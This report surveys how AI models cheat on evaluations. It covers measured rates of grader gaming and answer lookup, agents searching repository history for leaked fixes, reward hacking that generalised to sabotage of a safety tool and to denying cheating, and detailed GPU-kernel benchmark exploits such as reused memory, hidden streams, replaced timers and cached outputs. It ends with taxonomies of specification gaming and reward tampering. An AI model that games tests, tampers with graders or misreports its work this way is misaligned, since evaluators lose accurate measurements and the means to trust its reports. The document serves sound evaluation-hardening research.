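CAISI built an AI tool to search its past evaluations for cheating, and people checked the successful cases it found. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results for NIST in November 2025, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. The model's intentions do not matter under this definition, because an accidental shortcut distorts a measurement just as much as a deliberate one.

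They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model gets hold of information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Their rates are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found published answers online | 0.3% |
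| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or added special handling for tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed a server without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

The averages don't show how much the models differ. OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five cases of disabled checks and special handling on SWE-bench Verified, or 1% of its 498 tasks. In one case, o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, and it turned the check off instead.

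The CVE-Bench cases came from a weak test. The grader checked whether the server had stopped responding, and the server had stopped only because the model flooded it with data.

Failed attempts were much more common. All five models that CAISI examined on SWE-bench Verified edited test files at least once, but the harness restores the original files before grading. Counting only successes understates how often models try. The success rate also depends heavily on how well the designers protected the grader.

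#### Rates for 2026 models

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used language models to judge 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They found the highest violation rates on SWE-bench Pro. The table shows, for each model, the share of tasks with at least one passing attempt that was a confirmed violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
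| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the fall in cheating among the newest models came from fewer searches for answers in repository history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not give every model the same access to the history and the internet. GPT-6 Astra may have had less opportunity to cheat.

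The comparison also depends on which tasks each model passed, because a model that stops exploiting a task often fails it, and failed tasks aren't counted. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. This explains little of the drop in violation rate, since Fable 5 still had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

The automated judging seems reasonably reliable for clear cases. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed fully on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31. The researchers disagreed on the other eight, so some cases remain a matter of opinion.

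Such cases can change a headline result. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

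In hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules forbid. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, each over 475 runs. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, most would not admit to doing anything wrong, so evaluators cannot rely on a model's own account to find out whether it cheated.

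*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found far fewer attempts: 38 in 2,912 runs by fourteen models, or 1.3%. The highest rate for any one model was 5.3%. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the source code and the tests. One model tried and failed to guess the secret numbers that generated the test data. Eight attempts that exploited the tasks in other ways earned some credit, which the researchers removed.

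These studies count different things, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in about one in eight of AISI's runs, and on about two thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Luo and colleagues compared. The second figure covers only tasks the model passed, and a task counts as cheating if any passing attempt was a violation.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

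Gui tested whether agents still look for leaked answers when none are available. Gui chose 20 tasks, meant to be difficult, from three large open-source projects, removed all later commits and blocked the network. The agents had to propose a fix and could read the code but not change it. Each model attempted each task three times.

All eight models in the main comparison tried to find the answer at least once. They typically began with honest work and started searching when they got stuck. Some looked for later versions in the project's history, some examined Git's internal storage, and some searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. More models generally tried this on harder tasks, and none did on two of the easier ones.

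Some of these searches are hard to explain innocently because of the agents' written reasoning. On one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmarks often copy a whole repository, and that the fix might therefore still be there. Other cases are less clear. Gui's most serious category covers searches outside the repository, including listing the installed software, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. Gui accepts this explanation for one task about a build failure.

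Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline and found no attempts apart from a software query on that build task. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 Max and the 73% rate for Fable 5 contradict this. A model that doesn't search for answers on 20 tasks where it can only read files may still look them up when it has internet access.

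Gui attributes the searches to reinforcement learning in environments that leaked their answers. This would explain why the models keep searching when there is nothing to find, since searching would have raised their reward during training. But he did not compare models trained with and without leaks. Models could also have learned from public discussions that repositories sometimes contain the fix.

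### What learned exploits do to wider behaviour

An exploit learned in training may affect behavior beyond the task where it worked. Researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

Researchers started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. They gave it information about ways to exploit graders, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. The model learned to exploit the graders. At that point, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, its scores on all the tests for misaligned behaviour rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways.

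When the researchers asked the model to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to cheat* describes another test, in which the model worked as a customer-service agent and received a hidden offer from hackers to free it from its restrictions in exchange for secret access to the system. The model refused, but in its reasoning it weighed the lost opportunity against the risk of getting caught.

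Further training on human feedback, the usual way of making a model safe and helpful, only partly worked. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks. Tests that used only conversation would have missed this misalignment.

#### Permission to exploit

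The researchers also varied the instructions the model received during training. Some versions strictly warned it not to exploit the graders, while others permitted or even encouraged it. Anthropic calls the permissive version inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* includes one such prompt, which asks the model to exploit graders because this will help researchers understand their training environments.

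Permission to exploit the grader greatly reduced misalignment in other situations, and strict warnings against it led to much more. This is probably because the instructions change what the reward reinforces. Rewarding a model for an exploit it was warned against also reinforces disobedience. If the exploit was permitted, it is consistent with following instructions, so the training is less likely to generalize to deception or sabotage.

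This finding suggests that exploiting a grader does not by itself make a model broadly misaligned, and that what the act means in context matters. The technique does not make the grader more accurate, so a model trained this way can still earn high scores for bad work. Anthropic uses it in training Claude as a backstop for exploits that go undetected.

The experiment does not show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers told the model about the exploits in advance. Anthropic reports that it can be hard to predict which inoculation prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens their effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that misalignment can remain after common remedies but appear only when something in the context triggers it. *Shallow Beliefs* found that a different method, training the model on specially written documents, did not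 stop learned exploits from leading to wider misalignment.

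## Timing and correctness checks for GPU code

A grading program for GPU code has to check that the code gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. AI systems have found ways to fake both results.

A graphics processor, or GPU, carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two tables of numbers. AI models spend most of their computing time in kernels, so faster ones save a lot of money, but few engineers can write them well. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) note in *Kevin* that an efficient version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, took two years to produce for Nvidia's Hopper chips.

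AI systems can now write GPU kernels that run faster than those written by experts. The agent in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) wrote an attention kernel that gave correct results in all 182 test scenarios on Hopper chips and ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss a speedup just because an AI system produced it.

### How a benchmark checks and times a kernel

KernelBench, the best-known benchmark in this field, began with 250 tasks. Each is a working piece of a neural network written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the candidate has to do the same job with its own kernel, usually in Nvidia's CUDA language. The harness typically does the following:

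1. It generates random inputs of a fixed size, runs the PyTorch reference and stores the output.
2. It runs the candidate on the same inputs and checks that the two outputs agree within a tolerance, since a different order of additions gives slightly different rounding.
3. It runs the candidate many times and divides the reference's running time by the candidate's average time to get the speedup.

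The third step is harder than it looks, because the main processor hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting. The harness puts one marker before the kernel and another after it in the GPU's queue, called a stream, and the GPU records when it reaches each marker. A GPU can run several streams at once, but the markers time only the stream that contains them.

Timings also vary with the chip's temperature, clock speed and leftover data in its cache, as *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) points out. Many of the original KernelBench tasks were so small that the fixed cost of starting a kernel hid most of the difference between a good kernel and a bad one. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, enlarged these tasks. The running time of one task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

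### A kernel that computes nothing

The simplest exploit in KernelBench depended on how PyTorch manages memory. When a program finishes with a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block without erasing it and reuses it for the next request of a suitable size.

Suppose the reference writes the correct answer into a block of memory, and the harness releases that block after copying the answer elsewhere. The candidate then requests an uncleared output of the same size from PyTorch, receives the same block, and returns it unchanged. The harness compares two copies of the correct answer, and the candidate passes in almost no time. The comparison works properly, but the designers had assumed that the candidate produced whatever was in its output.

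A search process can reach this exploit gradually, because each additional shortcut raises the score a little more. Baronio and colleagues explain that a kernel could pass after computing only part of its output, because the old answer filled in the rest. If running time is proportional to the number of values computed, a kernel that computes half of them runs twice as fast, and one that computes a tenth runs ten times as fast.

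Baronio and colleagues fixed the flaw by running the candidate before the reference, so that there was no answer in memory to reuse. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) runs the reference first, as usual, but does not free the reference's memory until the check is over.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system for writing CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how language models translate a PyTorch operation into a working kernel and then improve it by evolution. In each round, the models see up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, along with measurements of where running time is spent. The models then propose four new kernels, which the harness tests.

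The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks. It reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of at least 50 times on a few. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. In its announcement, the company promised speedups of 10 to 100 times.

*Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch story, reports that a user of the social network X soon measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code. Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. The exploit was probably the reuse flaw, since Sakana used KernelBench. In its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver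 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana also mentioned exploits in the benchmark's tasks and apologised to readers. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real improvement would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme.

In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 when they left out the flawed tasks. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Just four speedups of 100 times among 200 tasks would raise the average by about 2 but barely change the median.

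Many of these tasks were flawed even when the harness worked perfectly. One kind required computing the average of a softmax, a function that turns *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The average is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can ignore its input and output 1/*n*. This is specification gaming, because the answer is correct for every input. METR had identified about 40 problematic tasks, including some with similar shortcuts and some with outputs so close to zero that small errors did not count.

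The revised paper introduced a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and the network's starting values and measures running time in several ways. It also uses language models to screen kernels before the slower hardware tests. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, which is accurate enough to save computing time but not to certify a kernel. On the new benchmark, the system's best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's.

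### Rules about what the code may contain

Exploits do more damage when a model trains on the scores. Baronio and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Kevin, a model that writes CUDA kernels. The reward was 0.3 plus the speedup for a correct kernel and zero for an incorrect one.

In early experiments, smaller models often cheated. They copied the PyTorch reference into their answers, and because the copy was correct and exactly as fast as the reference, it earned a score of 1.3. Some answers tried a broken CUDA kernel first and fell back on PyTorch when it failed, while others inherited the reference's code.

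The training method made this worse for models that could not yet write working kernels. It compared 16 answers to each task by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer earns *r* and the other 15 earn nothing, the average is *r*/16 and the standard deviation is *r*√15/16. The successful answer then gets a weight of

(*r* − *r*/16) / (*r*√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

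whatever the size of *r*. If half the answers succeed equally well, each gets a weight of only 1. A lone exploit among failures therefore receives very strong reinforcement, even if its reward is small.

The team switched to a more capable starting model and added rules. An answer scored zero if it contained PyTorch's neural-network functions, the words "try" or "except", which set up a fallback, or the word "pass", which appeared in the inherited code. Such rules are easy to apply and unambiguous, but they can reject harmless code and miss cheats that are written differently. The Stanford lab describes models that wrote a real CUDA kernel and then never called it, so requiring only that an answer contain a kernel would not be enough.

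The stronger model still avoided the hard part of some tasks. When asked to combine several operations into one kernel, it combined the trivial ones and left the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The ban on PyTorch functions stopped this too.

### Three families of exploit at Nvidia

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark with much heavier protection against exploits. They took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and had their own agents write fast solutions. Automatic checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The team sorted the exploits into three types.

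#### Concurrency

These exploits make code appear faster by doing work that the timer doesn't measure. Some submissions sent the real computation to a second stream and returned immediately, so the GPU reached the end marker in the first stream almost at once. The answer was ready by the time the harness checked it. Other submissions moved the work to background threads on the CPU.

Nvidia's harness bans extra streams, counts the running threads and waits for unfinished GPU work. The ban also rules out some legitimate uses of several streams, but Lin and colleagues accept this limitation because large kernels usually gain little from using more than one.

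One case involved a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. The recording captured its own stream, but the submission did not launch its kernel on that stream, so the recording stayed empty. The first pass still computed the right answer and passed the check, but every timed replay did nothing, which made the measured speed false. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

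#### State caching

The timing loop repeats the same calculation, so a candidate can store the answer during the correctness check and return it during timing. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that this trick produced implausibly large speedups in a separate project.

Lin and colleagues test each candidate on several random inputs, so code that always returns its first answer fails. Some agents wrote code that recognised repeated inputs by their memory addresses, which takes almost no time compared with checking all the numbers, and reused the earlier answers. The harness now copies the inputs before every run and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes each time.

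Other candidates returned an object that looked like a finished output but computed the result only when the harness compared it with the reference, after timing had ended. The harness blocks this by accepting only ordinary PyTorch tensors, the library's arrays of numbers.

#### Environment manipulation

Some candidates replaced the function that reports elapsed time with one that returned a smaller number. The harness records the memory addresses of its critical functions and checks after the run that they have not changed.

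Lin and colleagues also include lower precision in this family. A kernel that should work with 32-bit numbers uses 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster, and converts the result at the end. They defend against this with a tighter tolerance. Lower precision was the most common reason for rejection, with 259 submissions, followed by replaced timing functions with 134, hidden streams with 100 and stored outputs with 67.

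Using lower precision is a different kind of violation from manipulating the timer, because the kernel really is faster and the harness works correctly. Nvidia allows lower precision when the results meet tight tolerances. If each submission broke only one rule, the rejection rate would be about 8% without the lower-precision cases.

#### Checks that cheaters can study

Agents also tried to evade code inspection. Some submissions contained compiled machine code disguised as text, which a reviewer cannot read. Nvidia therefore has people review any solution before it becomes a new baseline.

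*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* reports on competitions with public evaluation code, where 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. After the organisers added fixed rules, checks for physically impossible speeds and a language-model judge, the rate fell to 0.37%. The 0.37% figure may be too low if some entrants found exploits that the new checks miss.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each kernel inside a complete AI system. A separate process times the whole system, so the kernel cannot access the timer, and work hidden in another stream still delays the result. If a kernel returns stale results, the model's output soon becomes visibly wrong.

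### The shortest possible running time

A result can be suspicious even if nobody knows how the code achieved it. A chip can perform only so many operations a second and move only so much data, which gives a lower limit on running time:

T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a chip can calculate and move data at once. Engineers call this limit the speed of light.

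The Stanford lab's example multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 tables of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100, which takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At 990 trillion operations a second, they take about 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both tables and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A kernel timed at less than 0.14 milliseconds has almost certainly not done the work. Even a time close to the limit is worth checking, because real kernels lose some time to overheads.

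Nvidia builds this limit into its score. If T_b is the time of an already optimised baseline and T_k is the candidate's time, the score is

S = (T_b − T_min) / [(T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)]

A candidate scores 0.5 for matching the baseline and 1 for reaching the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A candidate with a reported time of 25 microseconds would score 50 / (−25 + 50) = 2, which is outside the scale. Lin and colleagues send such cases for inspection to see whether the candidate cheated or the limit was wrong.

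The limit cannot catch every cheat. If a kernel takes five times the minimum when all its work is timed, hiding half of that work still leaves it at 2.5 times the minimum, which looks plausible.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a faulty kernel that was caught because it was suspiciously fast. Wafer, a company that develops AI-written kernels, saw an apparent 104x speedup on an AMD chip. The kernel used 256 bytes more of the chip's fast shared memory than the hardware provides. The driver allowed this without an error, and the kernel returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds.

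The garbage output passed because the task ended in a softmax over 16,384 values. These add up to 1, so they average about 0.00006, while the tolerance was 0.001. Even an output of all zeros would usually have passed. The multiplication in the task takes about 69 billion operations, and doing them at the reported speed would require roughly 20 times the peak rate AMD lists for the chip on 32-bit numbers. Wafer's estimate of 1,000 times is too high. The company now runs each kernel repeatedly on the same input and rejects it if any bit of the output changes. A newer version of AMD's driver blocks the kernel from starting. This account comes from Wafer, but the company published the code, and the arithmetic supports its main point.

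#### Honest kernels above the limit

Kernels can also beat a calculated limit legitimately. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models convert 30 scientific programs into GPU code without access to the evaluation code or the internet. Of the solutions that passed and kept the original algorithm, 103 beat the calculated limit for their task.

The limit was based on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and on fetching data again at each step. Of these solutions, 66 moved work to faster units that use fewer bits, then recovered the lost accuracy, and the other 37 kept data on the chip between steps. Changing the algorithm gave even larger gains. Gemini 4 Neon replaced a long series of time steps with a single precomputed operation and ran 201 times faster than the limit.

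A theoretical minimum runtime is only as reliable as its assumptions about the number of operations, the type of arithmetic and the data that has to move. The most reliable part is usually the time needed to read the input and write the output once, provided that the answer depends on all of the input. A measured time below the minimum is a reason to examine the code before calling it a cheat.

### Shortcuts in the test data

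An earlier round of the Omokage study found two exploits that did not tamper with the harness. In one, the task was to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The test generator gave each connection a random length from 0 to 256, so each point had about 25 connections of length zero. These linked the entire network, so every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this and beat the limit by factors of 24 to 78.

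Another task was to solve a large set of linear equations with a general method whose work grows with the cube of the number of equations. In each test equation, a single coefficient outweighed all the others combined. This allows Jacobi iteration, which needs much less computation, to reach the answer through repeated approximation. Five models switched to it and ran up to 54 times faster than the limit. On other equations, Jacobi iteration can be slow or fail.

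Zhang and colleagues recorded both cases as reward hacking. Under this report's definitions, they are specification gaming, because the harness worked as intended and the answers were right. Even that label is debatable for the second case, because the task description mentioned the special property and a good engineer might have used it.

The researchers replaced the random network with measured internet delays and the special equations with general ones. When they reran all the agents, only one solution across the two tasks beat the limit, and it did so by using lower precision.

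### Speedups that disappear elsewhere

A kernel can be correct and fast on a benchmark's inputs but not on others. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured this by showing agents one set of tests and keeping another hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. The study counts all of these as reward hacking, but the figure also includes ordinary overfitting, such as a kernel tuned too closely to one input size.

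*JustGoal* (2026) describes a blatant case in which GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. When the input size matched one from the tests, the kernel returned the input unchanged, which is correct only if the input contains no negative numbers. Its apparent speedup was 374×.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden inputs and a faster PyTorch baseline. According to the AI company Turing, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch's. Part of the fall came from the faster baseline, which would have lowered a legitimate kernel's score too. Two language models then examined the 453 kernels that still beat the baseline. They agreed on only six suspected hacks, two of which were legitimate.

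Hidden tests cover only some possible inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. At PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, researchers presented verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's basic tasks, written almost entirely by AI agents. Such a proof shows that a kernel is correct, but its speed must still be measured.

Speed can also depend on problem size and chip model. In *Metal-Sci* (2026), a GPT model made one scientific kernel 2.95 times faster at the sizes used in the search, but the gain did not carry over to a new size. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran correct kernels on several GPUs and found that a kernel's best speedup was typically 2.15 times its worst, and in one case 21.4 times. The share of kernels slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on one chip to 76% on another. As with Thompson's circuits, a solution can fit the hardware it evolved on without any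 cheating.

The gains shrink again when a kernel becomes part of a complete AI model. *FastKernels* (2026) found that speedups of up to 6.6 for individual kernels became at most 1.25 for the whole system. Much of this is simple arithmetic. If a kernel takes up a fraction *f* of the total running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole system becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times faster. With *s* = 6.6 and *f* = 0.24, that is about 1.25, so an entirely honest kernel could produce the same drop. Arithmetic does not explain the benchmark's other result, which is that only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the full system without changes.

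## How exploiting the machinery differs from exploiting the objective

A GPU kernel tuned to one chip and a kernel that tampers with the clock can both lose their speedup on another machine, but only the second is cheating. Researchers who collect such cases have grouped them in different ways.

### The classifications in use

Lehman and colleagues sorted their evolutionary anecdotes into four rough groups. One, "Selection gone wild", covers fitness functions that reward something other than what the experimenter wanted, and it includes Sims's falling towers. Another covers bugs in simulators and flaws in technology, and it includes his twitching swimmers. A third covers legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, such as Thompson's circuit. The last covers results that resemble biology.

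Some cases seem to be under the wrong heading. The program that deleted the answer files is in "selection gone wild", although the fault lay in how the grader handled a missing file. Conversely, Lehman and colleagues put a lens design under simulator bugs, although they say that it respected the formal specification, and nothing in their account suggests that the optics were wrong. An evolutionary algorithm had beaten two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick because the specification did not limit thickness. They also list under simulator bugs a case in which a bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm. This bug made a high score harder to reach, and evolution took five times as long as before to find a way to turn the robot by whipping its elbow around.

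Dharna and colleagues separate agents that exploit an imprecise objective from agents that pursue the stated objective through a weakness in the environment. The StarCraft II benchmark has one case of each. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy shields, and agents learned to let the shields regenerate so they could damage them again. Regeneration is a normal rule of the game, so this counts as exploiting the objective. Agents also ran out of bounds and let the built-in AI fight, which counts as exploiting the environment. But Dharna and colleagues concede that this second case would have changed category if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty instead of changing the boundary.

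Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use a broader definition in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post that accompanied a list of about 60 examples. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, so every exploit on the list is specification gaming. One is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Another is a simulated walker that exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

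*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines a narrower category, reward tampering, in which the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Gaming a reward function that the agent leaves unchanged does not count. Krakovna co-wrote this paper, the DeepMind post and *AI Finds A Way*, so the three schemes probably reflect different purposes more than competing views.

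Newer papers have not settled the vocabulary. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and the exploitation of environmental bugs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, gives a clearer list of four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the execution environment and neglecting qualities that nobody measures.

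### What counts as tampering

Everitt and colleagues define the reward process to include the program that computes the reward, the mechanism that supplies that program with information, and any means for a user to update it. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with the information the function receives. For example, a cleaning robot could rewrite its reward code or cover the camera it uses to look for dirt.

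Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and not rocks, so the intended values are θ_diamond = 1 and θ_rock = −1. At the start, the values wrongly favour rocks. They become correct if the agent visits the user's square, but the agent can also flip either value by stepping on a particular tile. An agent that maximizes this reward sets both values to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

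Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the chances of moving between states and the rewards. In that description, stepping on a tile that changes the reward is a move like any other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify tampering from the description alone. The designers also have to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what conditions they were relying on, such as the agent staying off such tiles.

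Substrate exploitation includes more than reward tampering. The program that deleted the answer files tampered with its reward process. Sims's swimmers did not, because they exploited an error in the simulation of their movement, and the scoring code correctly reported their simulated speed.

### Splitting the gap in two

A simple subtraction helps to compare these cases. As before, A(x) is the score that candidate x receives on the substrate as built, and I(x) is the score it would receive if the substrate matched its intended model. Let V(x) be the intended value, meaning the score the designer would give x after seeing exactly what it does. Then

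A(x) − V(x) = [A(x) − I(x)] + [I(x) − V(x)]

The first bracket is the substrate term, and the second is the specification term. The equation is an algebraic identity, not a published theorem. It holds for any choice of intended model because I(x) cancels. The two terms can have opposite signs, so both can be nonzero even when the total gap is zero.

The numbers in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, to show the pattern in four of the earlier cases.

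| Case | A | I | V | Substrate term | Specification term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling tower | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Sims's twitching swimmer | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| The evolved radio | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Thompson's circuit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The tower would also fall in an accurate simulator, so the gap between its score and its worth comes entirely from the scoring formula. The swimmer would barely move in accurately simulated water. Sims wanted speed, so a correct measurement of the swimmer's speed would also have been a fair measure of its worth.

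The radio has both specification error and substrate error. The formula rewarded amplified noise, so the circuit would have scored something even in a shielded room. The rest of its score came from nearby computers, which the experimenters left out when they pictured a self-contained oscillator. The exact split is debatable because the equipment sampled each signal for only two milliseconds, too briefly to reveal that the frequency wandered. The resulting error belongs to the specification term if the two milliseconds were part of the definition of a good oscillator, or to the substrate term if the experimenters took the sample to be a measurement of the true frequency.

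Thompson's circuit has no gap. He wanted a circuit that told two tones apart on the chip in front of him, he scored it by measuring that chip, and it worked. He had also deliberately dropped the usual design rules, so his intended model was the physical chip with all its quirks. Someone who took Boolean logic as the intended model would enter about 0 for I in this row, because the circuit fails in a logic simulation. The substrate term would then be 10 and the specification term −10, which still add up to zero.

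On either reading, the circuit depends completely on physics that ordinary chip designers ignore, yet it succeeds at its task. The falling towers fail at theirs without using any flaw in the simulator. So evidence that a design depends on its substrate is not evidence that it fails its task, or vice versa. V would be lower, though, if Thompson had wanted a design others could copy.

### Three criteria

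#### Which layer holds the flaw

The most obvious way to classify an exploit is to find the faulty part. This works for the swimmers, whose energy came from Euler's method, and for the towers, which exposed a carelessly written formula. It works less well when the fault is in how two parts fit together.

Dharna and colleagues describe agents that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft. The game had a display bug: if a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory, although the player had not made it and could not use it. The reward function counted items in the inventory without checking whether the player had crafted them, so the agents collected rewards for tools they did not have. Fixing either the display bug or the reward function would have stopped the exploit.

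Sometimes neither the reward function nor the environment is faulty by itself. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players. The points and the reappearing targets both worked as designed, so this is still specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues suspect that a slightly different layout would have prevented the behaviour, and conclude that nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment.

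#### Whether the score survives a faithful re-implementation

An evaluator can instead test for transfer by rebuilding the substrate from its intended model and rescoring the same candidate with the same formula. The drop in score directly estimates the substrate term, even if the evaluator doesn't know what the flaw is. In this test, the swimmers would lose their scores, unlike the towers.

The test can miss exploits and can also reject solutions that work. A second simulator that uses the same integration method and time step will produce the same free energy. Solutions that don't exploit a flaw also perform worse when moved, as Thompson's circuit did in a new region of the chip, so a drop in score means little unless ordinary candidates drop less. And if the intended model is wrong about what the designer needs, even a solution that works can show a large drop.

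*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that studies of reward hacking report whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Testing this means running the optimizer again to see whether it finds another exploit, because rescoring the old candidate shows only where its score came from. Sims got plausible swimmers after he repaired his simulator, but the search for carbon structures, once its first loophole was closed, produced structures that violated another physical law.

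#### Where the repair goes

Dharna and colleagues classify exploits partly by how they were fixed. They say that the hiders who ran away forever in the hide-and-seek game could easily have been listed under flawed objectives. They listed this case under the environment because the game's researchers had fixed it by changing both the reward and the arena.

Classifying exploits by their repairs has the advantage that repairs are public and show engineers which file to edit. But most exploits can be repaired in several ways, and the choice may come down to convenience. If Sims had penalized rapid twitching instead of fixing his integrator, the swimmers would count as a problem with the objective. His repair for the towers was to let each creature collapse before he began measuring, which could count as either a new formula or a new way of running the simulation.

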